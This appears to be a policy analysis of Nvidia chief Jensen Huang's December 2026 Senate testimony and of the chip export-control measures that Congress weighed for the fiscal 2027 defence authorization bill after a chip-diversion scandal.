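On 1 December the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. The hearing notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, lists him as the only witness. The committee members it lists include Banks, Warren and McCormick, as well as Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, who wrote the bill to reward informants. Exactly a year before the hearing, on the day the GAIN AI Act was defeated, Huang had been talking to reporters outside Johnson's office.

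The chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, offered the hearing as an example of bipartisanship in "a broken political environment". He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" and the key thrown away (the transcript is in Hendrix). The bills he had approved that morning are milder. They would leave H200 sales barred but let the Commerce Department and the president allow them.

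In equally strong terms, Warren summed up the bills as sending no chips or chipmaking equipment to China and tagging every chip that leaves the United States. But the texts allow licensed sales of H200s, licensed servicing of some chipmaking machines, and location checks that need not involve a tag.

In her opening statement, Warren also said America needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and that she would fight for this in the next Congress. She then set the subject aside, because she had not met an American of either party who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. Banks wants American dominance in AI and Warren wants limits on American AI companies, but, as is usual in this alliance, neither had to discuss the difference at the hearing.

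Warren asked whether Nvidia, in its licence applications, had played down the risk of Chinese military use. Huang defended the company, which had argued that China's army was unlikely to depend on American technology. An army can train a model on imported chips and keep using the model after the supply stops, so the risk remains even though a government preparing for war with the United States would be unwise to rely on American chips for its weapons.

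Along with his admission about smuggling, Huang told the senators that he had spent 30 years on engineering and "did not see clearly enough until recently Nvidia's place in geopolitics". That is hard to believe, because he had negotiated export licences with the president in person more than a year earlier.

### Nvidia's apparent change of side

The exchange between Banks and Huang was about the previous year's defeat of the GAIN AI Act. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill and make him abandon it, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

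Huang wrote in his testimony that Americans should get the best chips first, which gave Banks some reason to ask. A company can safely endorse the GAIN AI Act's aim in December 2026, because the act is no longer before Congress. Supporting AI OVERWATCH would have been a more meaningful commitment, but Huang did not support it in his written statement.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, and Nvidia had previously let customers choose whether to use it. The requirement covers buyers like Megaspeed. It also lets Nvidia argue that Congress no longer needs to mandate location checks, although the company could drop its own policy more easily than it could escape a law. The requirement could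 also be a sincere response to a bad month.

### What Trump wanted

Trump seems to have said nothing in public for or against the AI OVERWATCH Act. Senator Banks did his best to make it hard for him to object. His press release mentions Trump's policy or administration in almost every paragraph and presents the bill as reinforcing what Trump already does. That is accurate for Blackwell chips but less accurate for the review by Congress, which would limit Trump's freedom to allow exports, as he did with the H20 and again with the H200.

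Vetoing the defence bill would be politically difficult for Trump. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wanted more defence spending and money for the war with Iran, and would have to sign the bill almost regardless of what else it contained. A veto would also have been difficult in 2025, but the White House avoided the problem by having the GAIN AI Act removed before the bill reached the president. Whether officials would do that again therefore mattered more than whether Trump would veto the bill, and there is no public evidence that they tried after the scandal broke.

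Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI expected a bargain with concessions from each side. Marketplace took this to mean that Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia and Congress would get more control over chips. But Huang had already been back for ten days, so Congress had little left to offer on that point. The concessions in the texts, such as the shorter bar and the softer rule on servicing, are better evidence of bargaining.

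### Scott's approval

Scott's consent mattered because his committee has authority over export controls. The House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures, and Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker who needed to approve them. He gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time he had signalled support for the bills.

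He may have been persuaded on the merits, or he may have been waiting for changes to the text. He would also have been uncomfortable questioning Huang on national television about chips reaching China while holding up three bills on the subject that members of his own committee wanted.

### Preparation or scandal

Most of the legislation Congress was about to vote on predated the Alice Huang scandal. The Chip Security Act dated from May 2025 and AI OVERWATCH from that December. Mast's committee had approved all three bills, and they had been in the Senate's package for almost four months when the scandal broke. ARI, Heritage Action and American Compass had endorsed them by August.

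The scandal does not seem to have made the terms tougher. The bar on Blackwells was 18 months in both July and December, and the MATCH Act became milder in the negotiations. If outrage at Huang had shaped the bills, one would expect a longer bar or an end to H200 sales.

The bills also fit the scandal poorly. Megaspeed was a Singapore company, and the suspicion is that chips sold to it legally ended up in China's hands. A bar on selling Blackwells to China would not have stopped Nvidia from supplying Megaspeed. The location checks might have exposed any diversion, and the language on remote access might have covered any rentals to Chinese firms. The MATCH Act is unrelated to the case. These measures stood to benefit from the scandal because they were already written, and in a crisis Congress can pass a finished bill far more easily than write a new one.

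But preparation had not been enough in 2025. The GAIN AI Act had reached much the same point with backing from both parties and Microsoft, yet the White House and Nvidia got it removed in the last days of the negotiations. By September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were making the same request of the same administration, and without the scandal they would have had a fair chance of succeeding. In November it became politically riskier to help them. Johnson spoke of a consensus, the White House kept quiet, and Scott declared his support for the first time.

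The scandal therefore probably decided whether the measures survived, though their content came from the earlier work. This cannot be proved, because the result might have been the same without the scandal. The records that Mast published in November would have embarrassed the Commerce Department anyway, and prosecutors had been bringing smuggling cases all year. Even on the day of the hearing, Steinhauser put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at no more than 65 per cent.

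### The text of 8 December

The negotiators' text followed within days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, lists Mike Rogers of Alabama, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as its sponsor. It has a section on a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies the compromise between the two chambers.

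Only some of the defence bill's nine divisions are about defence. One reauthorises the State Department, another deals with water projects, and a third is called the Fix Our Forests Act. The chip bills were competing for space with other legislation that Congress wanted to finish before the end of the year. None of the division titles mentions chips or export controls, but the three measures could still be in the bill, since provisions of this size usually appear as sections within a division and the last division is called "Other Matters".

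On 8 December the text was a new bill without a number, so the House and the Senate both still had to vote on it. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of the three bills that has not become law by then will lapse. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress and repeat the committee votes.
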